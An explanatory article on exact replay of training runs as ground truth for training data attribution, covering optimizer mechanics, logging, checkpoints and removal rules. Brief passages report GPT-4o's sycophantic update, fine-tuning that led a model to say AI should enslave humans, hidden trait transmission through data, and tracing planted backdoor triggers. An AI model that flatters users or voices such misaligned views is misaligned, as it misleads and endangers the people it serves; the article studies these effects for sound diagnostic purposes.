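# Exact replay of training runs as ground truth for what a training batch did to a model

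## What replay measures and what a training step consists of

Exact replay measures how a particular set of training data changed a machine learning model. An investigator starts from a copy of the model saved before it trained on that data, reruns the rest of the training without the data, and compares the result with the model from the original run. The method belongs to training data attribution, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior by the data it was trained on.

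Suppose a company fine-tunes a finished language model in 60 successive updates, each on a small new dataset. After the last update, users notice that the model agrees with almost anything they tell it, and the company suspects the data in update 40. Testing the version saved just after update 40 would show whether the behavior was already there, but the twenty later updates may have weakened the effect or built on it. Reverting to version 39 would remove the suspect data but also discard all the later improvements. The company needs a new model with the same training history except for the suspect data.

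OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case of this kind. An update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later, which solved the problem for users, but the cause was harder to identify. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each change may have contributed.

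The suspect batch is the set of training examples whose effect is in question. A model's update history is the ordered sequence of all its training steps, including fine-tuning after release.

### One training step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules that use them to turn an input text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training changes only the weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given example. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that came next.

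The gradient of the loss holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Moving every weight a short way in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss on that example. In practice the training program averages the gradient over a group of examples, the batch, before it changes anything. The simplest version of this procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and one step of it is

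$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch, $|B_t|$ is the number of examples in it, and $\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the weights move. A schedule usually raises it over a short warm-up and then lowers it, so the same batch moves the weights further at some points in training than at others. The gradient also depends on the current weights, so a batch's contribution at step $t$ depends on all earlier steps, and every later step starts from weights that the batch helped to set.

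A batch is often too large for a processor's memory, so the program splits it into microbatches, computes the gradient on each in turn and adds up the results. This is called gradient accumulation. The weights change only after the whole batch is processed. For example, four microbatches of 8 examples make one step on 32 examples. If the suspect examples fill one microbatch, the other three are still part of the same step. A suspect batch can also span many steps. All the data of update 40, for instance, might fill several hundred.

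Developers rarely train large models with plain SGD. The usual choice is an optimizer called AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1} \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the batch's average gradient. Apart from a correction for the earliest steps and a slight shrinking of the weights, AdamW moves each weight in proportion to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. The two averages and a step counter make up the optimizer state. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that these averages carry a disturbance from one step to the next. A batch therefore leaves a trace in the optimizer state as well as in the weights. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about a third of a gradient's first contribution to $m$ is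 still there ten steps later. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, its contribution to $v$ takes about 700 steps to fall by half, and all that time it slightly alters the size of the steps that other data produce.

Training also involves chance. The program may shuffle the data, start from random weights, or switch off random parts of the network at each step. It makes these choices using a generator whose output depends only on a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed produces the same choices.

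A checkpoint is a stored copy of the weights and the optimizer state at one point of training. The optimizer state is needed because a run that restarted with empty optimizer averages would take different steps. The execution log records the data order, random seeds, learning rates and step boundaries. With both, someone can retrace the training from the checkpoint on.

### The replay effect

In a deletion replay, the investigator starts from a checkpoint older than the suspect batch and repeats the logged training with that batch removed and everything else kept. The replay effect is the difference this makes to some measured quantity $f$:

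$$\text{replay effect} = f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

The original run ends after $T$ steps with weights $\theta_T$. The replay repeats those steps without the suspect batch's contribution at step $t$ and ends with weights $\theta'_T$. If the suspect data appeared in many steps, the replay omits it from each one, and the difference between $\theta_T$ and $\theta'_T$ measures the combined effect on the weights.

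*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for one example at one step, with $f$ as the loss on a chosen test example, and calls the result trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Other scores work equally well as $f$. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the loss, the margin between a right and a wrong answer, and the log probability of an output. For the sycophantic model, $f$ could be the share of test questions on which the model endorses a user's false claim.

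The meaning of a replay effect's sign depends on what $f$ measures. If $f$ is a loss, a positive effect means that the model predicts worse without the batch, so the batch had helped. If $f$ counts sycophantic answers, a negative effect means that the model gives fewer of them without the batch, so the batch had increased sycophancy. Papers also differ in the order of subtraction, and Wang and colleagues themselves reverse it for the older, dataset-wide version of leave-one-out.

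A model with a single weight $w$ illustrates the calculation. Let $w$ start at 0, let the loss on a training number $z$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$, and let the learning rate be 0.5. The gradient is $w - z$, so each step moves $w$ halfway towards the current number. Training on 4, then 0, then 2 takes $w$ to 2, 1 and 1.5. Replaying the run without the 4 leaves $w$ at 0 until the last step, which moves it to 1. The loss on the number 4 is 3.125 for the original model and 4.5 for the replayed one, so the replay effect is 1.375.

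If the 4 comes last instead, making the order 0, 2, 4, the original run ends at 2.5 with a loss of 1.125. The deletion replay again ends at 1 with a loss of 4.5, so the effect is 3.375. The same example has more than twice the effect it had before because no other example comes after it.

In a real network, later data can strengthen or weaken the effect of earlier data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage on quantum computing seen early in training. If many similar passages follow, the early one matters less to the finished model, because the model could have learned the same things from the later ones. The early passage keeps more of its influence if few others cover the subject.

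### Why this is a causal comparison

The two models in a replay have the same starting point, later data and random choices. If nothing else changed between the runs, any difference between the models comes from the suspect batch.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, treat training on an example at a certain step as a treatment and the model's later performance as the outcome. The causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens for a patient given a drug, and the records of a finished training run likewise contain only one, which is why Lesci and colleagues estimate average effects over groups of examples. But training is a computation, so an investigator with a checkpoint and a log can run it to produce the missing outcome.

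Searching the training data for text that resembles the unwanted output is much easier. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which takes seconds to find word-for-word matches to an open model's output in its 4.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. They warn users against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. A phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model could have learned it without any particular one of them.

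*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between resemblance and influence. It compared two ways of finding the training passages behind a language model's factual answers, an ordinary keyword ranking and a gradient-based method. The keyword ranking was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer when the model took one further training step on them. Many of the passages found by the gradient method did not contain the fact and only reinforced common names or the general kind of answer. The two criteria aligned more closely in larger models with more training.

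Data can also cause a behavior that it does not resemble. In a *Nature* paper on what they call emergent misalignment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. A search of the 6,000 examples for texts about enslaving humans would have found nothing. When the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user explicitly ask for it, the broad misbehavior did not appear. The two datasets had almost the same text but very different effects, which the researchers discovered only by training a model on each.

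Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They prompted one model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers alone. The second model then named the owl as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect. The finding may be less general than it first appeared. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the fine-tuning prompt.

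Searching the data is still a sensible way to find possible causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. It then found that the reward signal for that personality favored outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. This makes the reward a very likely cause. But OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the reward, and only that comparison would measure how much of the increase the reward caused.

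### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"What did this data do?" can mean at least three things, and they can have different answers for the same data.

The replay effect concerns one occurrence of the data in one particular run. The idea goes back to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019). *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* defines a "counterfactual SGD" that starts from the same weights and goes through the same batches with one example absent, and calls the resulting difference in weights the SGD-influence. This definition drops the example from every step that uses it, which is just one step in a single pass through the data. Wang and colleagues credit Hara, Nitanda and Maehara with the idea and explicitly define the removal at one step.

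Removing the data $z$ from the whole dataset is a different intervention. If $A$ is the training procedure and $D$ the dataset, it compares $f(A(D \setminus \{z\}))$ with $f(A(D))$. Traditional theory assumes that the order of the examples does not affect the result of $A$. This holds for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, if training reaches it. Large language models often see each example once and stop well short of any such point, so order does affect the result. Repetition also matters. If the conversations that taught the model to flatter were in both update 40 and update 52, removing them from update 40 alone might change almost nothing, because the model would still see them in update 52. Removing them from the dataset could make the flattery disappear. An operator who saw only the first result might wrongly clear the data, although that result showed only that the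 occurrence in update 40 made little difference.

A third quantity is the average effect over many possible runs. Bae and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta(D \setminus \{z\};\xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(\theta(D;\xi))\big]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the batch order, and $\mathbb{E}_\xi$ for the average over them. It describes what the data tends to do under a given training recipe, and no single model need behave that way. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, treat the random choices as a nuisance to average away. For a developer deciding whether to use a dataset in the next model, that is reasonable. The operator in the example has a particular model with a particular history, and the random choices that shaped it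 are part of what needs explaining.

Wei and colleagues also distinguish how much a training example contributed to a model from how sensitive the finished model is to it. Someone who has only the final weights cannot measure the contribution, but they can measure the sensitivity by training the model a little further with and without the example. The two may well differ, because further training on an example might barely change a model that has already learned it thoroughly, however much the example changed the model the first time.

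Researchers call the replay effect ground truth because they measure it by removing the data and training again, which produces the outcome that other attribution methods are designed to predict. Most work still estimates the effect, because measuring it takes a separate training run for each example or batch. Hara and colleagues considered this demanding even for about 100 examples.

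## How an exact replay is run, step by step

An exact replay requires the training program to save a log and checkpoints during the original run, before anyone suspects a batch. Once someone does, the investigator first repeats the training from a checkpoint with nothing removed, to confirm that this reproduces the original model. The investigator then repeats the training without the suspected batch and tests both models.

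*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that does most of this for language models. It is designed for companies that have been asked to erase people's data, and it produces the model that the same training would have given if that data had contributed nothing. An investigator can use the same system for attribution by keeping the original model as well and measuring how the two differ.

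### A replay by hand

The one-weight model from the previous section, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$ and learning rate 0.5, is small enough to replay by hand. The weight $w$ again starts at 0. The batches are now 2, 10, 2 and 2, and the 10 is the suspect batch.

| Step | $x$ | $w$ in the original run | $w$ in the deletion replay | Replay minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
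| 2 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 (skipped) | −4.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.75 | 1.5 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.875 | 1.75 | −1.125 |

A checkpoint saved after step 1 holds $w = 1$. The identity replay starts there, trains on 10, 2 and 2, and ends at 2.875, as the original run did. The deletion replay skips the suspect batch, 10, and ends at 1.75, so the replay effect on $w$ is −1.125. Without the suspect batch, the loss on the number 10 rises from 25.4 to 34.0 and the loss on the number 2 falls from 0.38 to 0.03, so the batch had helped the model on 10 and hurt it on 2.

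The skipped update had moved $w$ by +4.5, four times the size of the final effect. Steps 3 and 4 shrank the difference because each of them pulls both models halfway towards 2 and so halves the distance between them. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, use a general version of this calculation to estimate the effect of a whole training stage. For plain SGD, a small difference $\delta$ between two runs becomes approximately

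$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

after one more step, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. In the example the curvature is 1, so the factor is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and two later steps turn −4.5 into −1.125. A large network has a different curvature in each direction. Where the curvature is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and the difference grows.

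Subtracting the suspect update from the finished model can't replace the replay. In this example, it would give $2.875 - 4.5 = -1.625$, far from the correct 1.75. Steps 3 and 4 moved the weight down in the original run, because it was above 2, but moved it up in the replay. A deletion replay has to recompute every later gradient, so it needs the later training data.

### What the training program logs

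X's training program writes a plan before the run starts, with one record for each microbatch:

$$p_j = (I_j,\; s_j,\; \eta_j,\; u_j,\; a_j)$$

Here $I_j$ is the ordered list of example IDs in microbatch $j$, $s_j$ is its random seed, $\eta_j$ is the learning rate, and $u_j$ is the index of the optimizer step the microbatch contributes to. The accumulation flag $a_j$ is 1 if the microbatch is the last one before the weights change and 0 otherwise. If four microbatches make up a step, their records share a value of $u$ and have the flags 0, 0, 0 and 1.

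Before processing each microbatch, the program resets all random number generators to a seed computed from a base seed and the microbatch's position. Random choices therefore do not depend on how many random numbers earlier steps used. The program reads the learning rate from the record, so skipping a step cannot shift the rest of the schedule.

During training the program writes the same information to a binary log, with exactly 32 bytes per microbatch:

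| Field | Bytes | Use in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the ordered example IDs | 8 | Checks that the list of IDs is the right one |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the step |
| Optimizer step number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to its step |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the shape of the data |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the end of an accumulated step |
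| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged entry |

Each log entry has a fixed size and can't hold an arbitrary number of example IDs, so a separate file, the ID manifest, stores the full ordered lists. Before a replay, the program recomputes the tags from the manifest and compares them with the log. It also computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint of the file's content, and compares it with one recorded earlier. With the standard function SHA-256, changing a single bit produces a different hash. These checks catch accidental damage, but not tampering by someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash.

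Neither file contains any training text. The investigator also needs the dataset, tokenized exactly as before, and the same training code and software versions. X's release therefore includes hashes of the prepared data and the exact revision of every model and outside program.

A system could log the updates instead of the data. *ZOCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a training method that tries a random change to the weights, measures whether the loss rises or falls, and moves the weights along that change or against it. A seed and a few numbers fully describe each step, so the program can restore a crashed run without the training data. Such a log would support an identity replay but not a deletion replay, because removing a batch changes the weights from which later steps start, and the logged step sizes no longer apply.

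Logs from many updates also have to form one continuous history. Developers sometimes return to an old checkpoint and train differently from there, so the records may contain two versions of step 150, only one of which shaped the finished model. In *AutoRL* (2026), a system in which AI agents manage reinforcement learning runs, each resumed run records its parent run and the checkpoint it started from. The history of a run resumed from checkpoint 100 includes the parent's first 100 steps and excludes its later ones. The company with 60 updates would need an unbroken chain of such records from update 40 to the finished model.

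### Choosing the checkpoint

X numbers each checkpoint by the step that comes next, so checkpoint $k$ is the state just before step $k$. The program looks up the suspect IDs in the plan, finds the earliest step $u_{\min}$ that used any of them, and loads the latest checkpoint with $k \le u_{\min}$. The logged run saved that checkpoint before using any of the suspect examples, so they had no effect on it.

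One of X's runs had 1,266 steps, with a checkpoint every 250. To remove 203 examples from late in the run, the program could start at the checkpoint at step 750. To remove 203 examples from the middle, it started at step 250. To remove 1,013 examples scattered at random, it had to start from the beginning, because some of them fell within the first 250 steps.

If the replay is exact, any checkpoint saved before the suspect batch's data was first used will lead to the same final model, so choosing the latest of these only saves computation. A later checkpoint would spoil the comparison because its weights already reflect part of the batch's effect. The search for the earliest step should therefore cover every occurrence the investigator means to remove. For example, if update 12 used some of the same conversations as update 40 under other IDs, a search for update 40's IDs would miss them.

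The checkpoint must also be complete. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* that the standard checkpoint functions of the time mainly saved the weights. A program that resumed from such a file could not repeat the original run because it had lost the state of its random number generators and the shuffled order of the data. Their tool, DETrain, saves the generators' state and recovers the data order by rerunning only the shuffling from the earlier epochs. X's plan already lists the order and the seeds, so neither step is needed.

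Even a complete checkpoint can load incorrectly. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language model training. Faults in converting, loading or resuming a checkpoint usually raise no error, so the system compares the state after resuming with the state when it was saved, bit by bit in every training process. Its checks of the whole training process found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent.

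### The identity replay

The investigator now trains from the chosen checkpoint to the end with nothing removed, and compares hashes of the final weights and optimizer state with those of the original run. If both match, the replay is bit-identical to the original, which means the checkpoint loaded correctly, the log contains everything that mattered, and the hardware repeated the same arithmetic. If either differs, something other than the suspect batch can change the model, and it would also affect the deletion replay.

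The optimizer state belongs in the comparison, even though users only ever meet the weights, because the model may receive further updates.

Equal losses are much weaker evidence of an exact replay than equal hashes. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, from the documentation of retrain, a program for reinforcement learning on language models, reports a test of this. The developers captured the exact input to a single optimizer step, including the state of the random number generators, and repeated the step on a GPU. The inputs, starting weights and loss all matched, but the final weights differed by 8.2 to 8.4% of the size of the update, and another repetition differed by a similar amount. The developers attribute this to the GPU's arithmetic. They consider the match good enough for comparing speed and memory use, which is the tool's purpose. It could be far too loose for attribution, since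 a few suspect examples in a large batch may contribute less than 8% of an update.

A replay program also has to repeat the original run's operations in the same order. The method that Sun and colleagues study adds random noise to the weights, subtracts twice that noise, and then adds it again. These operations would cancel in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounds after each one, so the weights end up slightly changed. When the researchers left these operations out of a replay, the error in the weights grew with every increase in length they tried, from 200 to 800 steps.

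Xu and colleagues tested identity replay with DETrain on 29 training programs for models such as BERT and ResNet50. They ran each program twice from the beginning and four more times from arbitrarily chosen checkpoints, and all six runs of each program produced the same weights. Without DETrain, two runs of one program with the same seed had produced image classifiers that withstood an attack on 28% and 48% of test images. One of their motives was to help auditors use a faithful replay to trace the source of a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted in a model through its training data.

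Some experiments check only that the runs match before the change. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small language models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. In three of the four runs for each seed, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200. They hashed the weights after step 199 and found that the four runs with the same seed were bit-identical, even across two machines. An identity replay carried to the end also tests the steps after the change, where an unrelated difference could still enter.

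### The deletion replay

With the control passed, the program goes back to the checkpoint and removes the suspect batch. For every logged microbatch from that point on, X's program does the following:

1. It resets the random number generators to the logged seed and sets the logged learning rate.
2. It assembles the microbatch in the logged order. In place of each removed example it inserts a fixed dummy text whose loss has weight zero.
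3. It adds up the weighted losses, computes the gradient and adds it to the gradient accumulated so far.
4. If the flag marks the end of a step, it applies the optimizer update, provided that at least one remaining example contributed. Otherwise it leaves the weights and the optimizer state as they are.

The dummy text keeps the other examples in their original places. Because the program sums the losses instead of averaging them, removing one example leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. This is one of several possible removal rules, and each can lead to a different final model.

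An identity replay can be checked against the original model, but nobody has a stored copy of the model trained without the batch to check a deletion replay against. X therefore produced that model twice. One run, which X calls the oracle, used the original data store and gave the removed examples zero weight. The other used a new data store from which X had deleted those examples. Matching hashes show that the result is repeatable and that the replay did not use the deleted text. An investigator who is allowed to keep the data could instead run the deletion replay twice.

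X proves by induction that the two runs must agree. Let $S_j$ be the complete state after microbatch $j$, consisting of the weights, the optimizer state and any accumulated gradient. One step of the program computes

$$S_j = F_E(S_{j-1},\, B_j,\, s_j,\, \eta_j,\, a_j)$$

where $B_j$ is the microbatch, with dummies in the removed places, and $F_E$ is the training code in a fixed environment $E$ of hardware and software. Both runs load the same checkpoint, so they start in the same state. Suppose they still agree after microbatch $j-1$. They then read identical copies of the remaining examples, insert the same dummies, and take the same seed, learning rate and flag from the log. If $F_E$ always gives the same output for the same input, they also agree after microbatch $j$, and so on to the end of the run.

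X calls this argument elementary, and its only difficulty is the assumption about $F_E$, which real training software often violates. The same reasoning helps with attribution because it shows that the deletion replay and the original run are identical up to the first step that used a suspect example.

### Results on three language models

X tested the system on two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Pythia models were trained further on Wikipedia text. The Llama model was trained for five epochs on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Each epoch uses every example once, so removing 400 examples removed 2,000 of the 20,000 uses.

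| Model | GPU | Optimizer steps | Examples removed | Numbers compared in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | RTX A6000 | 1,266 | 20, 203, 203 or 1,013 of 20,256 | 162,322,944 |
| Pythia 2.8B | A100, 80 GB | 1,266 | 1,013 of 20,256 | 2,775,208,960 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RTX A6000 | 625 | 400 of 4,000 | 1,498,482,688 |

The identity replay was bit-identical to the original run for all three models, in both the weights and the optimizer state. All six deletion replays were also bit-identical to their oracles. The four on Pythia 160M removed examples from early, middle and late parts of the run and from random positions, so the result does not depend on where the removed examples were.

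Each run used a single GPU. Developers train large models on many GPUs, and an exact replay would need those GPUs to combine their results in the same order as in the original run. X has not shown exact replay on multiple GPUs.

The program must also keep its log and checkpoints from the start of any training that someone may later want to replay. X began logging when the additional training began, so these experiments could not have removed a batch from the models' original pretraining. Similarly, a company that starts logging at update 41 cannot use replay to remove the batch from update 40.

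The oracle and the deletion replay share most of their code, which limits what their agreement can prove. If a bug gave the dummy text a small weight, both runs would train on it and their hashes would still match. The identity replay would not reveal the bug either, because it contains no dummies. An independently written second implementation of the removal would be a stronger test.

### Measuring the behavior on both models

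The hashes of the original model and the deletion replay should differ. If they match, the removal did not change a single bit, and a likely reason is that the program never found the suspect IDs. The investigator then computes the measured quantity $f$ for both models to see how much the difference matters.

In X's Llama models, for example, the average probability the model gave to correct answers about the removed authors fell from 0.1683 in the original to 0.1669 after the deletion replay. The replay effect was therefore only about −0.001, even though the removal was exact to the last bit. X warns against reading this as a finding about forgetting, because nobody had tested the model before its training on TOFU, and it may have learned very little about these authors from that training.

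A measure aimed at the suspect data is most likely to detect an effect. Speck and Shepard measured their models' loss on the inserted passage, comparing models that had seen it with otherwise identical models that had seen a different passage in the same place. Before the insertion the difference was exactly zero, as expected for bit-identical models. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better for all eight seeds, with loss lower by an average of 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for another.

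Behaviors such as sycophancy show up only in generated answers, and generating text adds noise of its own. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a measurement in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers. The investigator can measure this noise by testing the original model repeatedly, and should not report an effect smaller than the variation between those tests. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), the disagreement between repeated passes disappeared with GPU routines whose results do not depend on which requests the server processes together. Without such routines, it helps to average over repeated generations. For example, *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, averages five rounds of answers from each retrained model.

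Removing an unrelated batch of the same size shows whether the content of the suspect batch mattered or whether any change to the training would have had the same effect. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used this control in reinforcement learning. He rewarded a language model for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then retrained it without the rewarded outputs and tested it on 20 new prompts. The share of answers containing "QZXBT" fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 with three seeds, though with 20 prompts a drop of 0.15 is only three answers. Removing an equal number of other outputs left the share unchanged every time.

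The behavior that the suspect batch was supposed to teach is also worth measuring. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines models that learned to contradict users even when the users were right. Models trained without one of the datasets did this less often and still rejected more than 90% of false statements. A company could use such a result to decide whether it can drop a dataset from future training without losing the behavior it was meant to teach.

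Sometimes the behavior remains after the batch is removed. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes training runs whose loss suddenly jumped, often on particular batches. Returning to an earlier state and skipping those batches only delayed the jumps, which suggests that the weights and optimizer state had already become unstable. If the model without update 40 were as sycophantic as the original, the company would have to examine the other updates and check whether any contained the same data.

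## What it means to remove a batch

"Train again without this data" can mean several procedures, which generally produce different models. X's replay gives each suspect example zero weight but keeps its place in the batch. An investigator could instead shrink the batch, refill it with later data, replace the suspect examples with neutral text, or skip the whole optimizer step.

Suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients for one weight are 1, 1, 1 and 5, where the 5 comes from the suspect example. The table shows the average gradient under each rule.

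| Removal rule | Average gradient | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 2 | |
| Zero weight, slot kept | 3/4 = 0.75 | Nothing, if the program still divides by 4 |
| Smaller batch | 3/3 = 1 | Weight of the other examples, batch shape |
| Repacking (next example has gradient 3) | 6/4 = 1.5 | All later batches, often the number of steps |
| Neutral text with gradient 2 | 5/4 = 1.25 | The model trains on the new text |
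| Skipped step | No update | The other three examples drop out too |

### What changes besides the data

Zero weight is the narrowest change, but only if the loss's denominator stays fixed. Many training programs divide the loss by the number of tokens that count towards it. If a suspect text supplies 900 of a batch's 1,500 tokens, removing it makes each of the other 600 count 2.5 times as much. X avoids this by summing the losses, and notes that other normalizations would define legitimate but different counterfactuals. Zero weight also fits the theory of influence functions, a family of estimates of what data did to a model. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that these approximate how a prediction would change if one example's weight grew by a tiny amount. Deletion is a larger change to the same weight, from one to zero.

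Shrinking the batch can change the random draws as well as the denominator. If the program draws random numbers for each example, a batch of three uses fewer than a batch of four, and every later draw shifts. Resetting the generator before each microbatch, as X's program does, confines the shift to the microbatch that lost an example. The GPU may also add up a smaller batch in a different order, which changes the rounding.

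Repacking keeps the batches full by moving later examples forward, so almost every later step trains on a different group of examples. It can also shorten the run. Without the 1,013 scattered examples, X's Pythia runs would need about 1,203 steps instead of 1,266, at 16 examples per step.

Shortening the run complicates the learning rate schedule. The schedulers in *optim*, part of the OLMo-core library for training language models, compute the rate from the current step or token count and the planned maximum. Someone who repacks the data can either keep the old maximum, so that training stops before the rate has fallen all the way, or shorten the schedule, which changes the rate at nearly every step.

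Replacing the suspect text with neutral text keeps the batch size, the schedule and the number of steps the same. But the replacement has its own gradient, so the comparison measures the suspect text's effect relative to that particular substitute. The experiment that replaced one row of text at step 200 made this kind of comparison. The company could use this to separate the effect of the flattery from the effect of the subject matter, by replacing the flattering answers in update 40 with plain answers to the same questions.

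Skipping the step is the simplest rule to program, and it is suitable when the suspect batch fills the whole step. If the batch fills only part of the step, skipping also removes the rest of the step's data.

Some training programs already skip steps for other reasons, which complicates every rule for removing a batch. The optimizer in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer* skips an update if the loss or the size of the gradient is more than six standard deviations above its average over recent steps (128 by default). Removing a batch changes those averages, so it could change which later steps the program skips. The investigator has to choose between repeating the original run's skips, which is possible only if they were logged, and applying the skip test again during the replay.

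### An empty AdamW step still moves the weights

When every example in a step has zero weight, the gradient is zero. Under plain SGD the weights then stay where they are, so an empty step and a skipped step are the same thing. Under AdamW they are not. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from a widely used library for training neural networks, gives the full update, which in the notation used here is

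$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}$$

The factor $1-\eta_t\lambda$ is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) separated it from the gradient of the loss in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, so it acts even when that gradient is zero. The terms $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ depend on the step counter $t$ and correct for both averages starting at zero. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

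Suppose that late in training a weight is 1, with $m = 0.1$ and $v = 0.01$. The learning rate is 0.001, and the other settings are PyTorch's defaults: $\lambda = 0.01$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The suspect batch's gradient is −0.1 and the next batch's gradient is 0.1.

| Run | Weight after the suspect step | Weight after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99919 | 0.99836 |
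| Replay with an empty step | 0.99909 | 0.99817 |
| Replay that skips the step | 1.00000 | 0.99899 |

The empty step moved the weight by 0.00091 with no data. Weight decay accounts for 0.00001 of this, and the rest comes from the momentum stored in $m$ from earlier batches. The step also lowered $m$ to 0.09 and $v$ to 0.00999, and advanced the counter.

Right after the suspect step, the replay effect on this weight is −0.00010 with an empty step and +0.00081 with a skipped one, so even the sign depends on the rule. The empty step removes only the suspect gradient, while skipping also delays the update from earlier batches' momentum. If the later gradients stayed at 0.1, the gap between the two replays would at first shrink by about a tenth per step, because the skipping run applies that momentum one step later. The gap would not close completely, because the empty step also changed $v$, which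 affects the size of later steps. The choice therefore matters most when the suspect step is close to the end of the run.

The counter matters mostly at the start. For the same two averages, the step is about 14% smaller at a count of 3 than at a count of 2, but after thousands of steps, a difference of one count has almost no effect. A counter that never advances is a more serious fault. OLMo-core documents such a bug in its step-skipping version of AdamW. The bug made the effective learning rate 2.2 times the specified one.

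An investigator can choose between these rules without noticing. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the library's optimizers take a step when a gradient is zero but skip it when no gradient exists. A program that processes a batch of zero-weight dummies therefore takes an empty step, while one that never loads the batch takes none. X's program has an explicit rule to skip empty steps. X treats this rule as part of the definition of the deletion and notes that a replay with empty steps would be a different target.

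### Three rules on the same model

X compared three of the rules on Pythia 160M. Slot masking gave the removed examples zero weight, filtering dropped them from their microbatches, and repacking built new full batches from the remaining data. For each of four removal patterns, all three replays started from the same checkpoint and used the same remaining examples. X then measured how far each final model was from the oracle, a separately trained model that also used slot masking.

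The measure was the L2 distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights.

| Removed examples | Steps from checkpoint to end | Slot masking | Filtering | Repacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early | 1,266 | 0 | 3.1943 | 3.2366 |
| 203, middle | 1,016 | 0 | 1.7244 | 2.6036 |
| 203, late | 516 | 0 | 0.3264 | 1.9461 |
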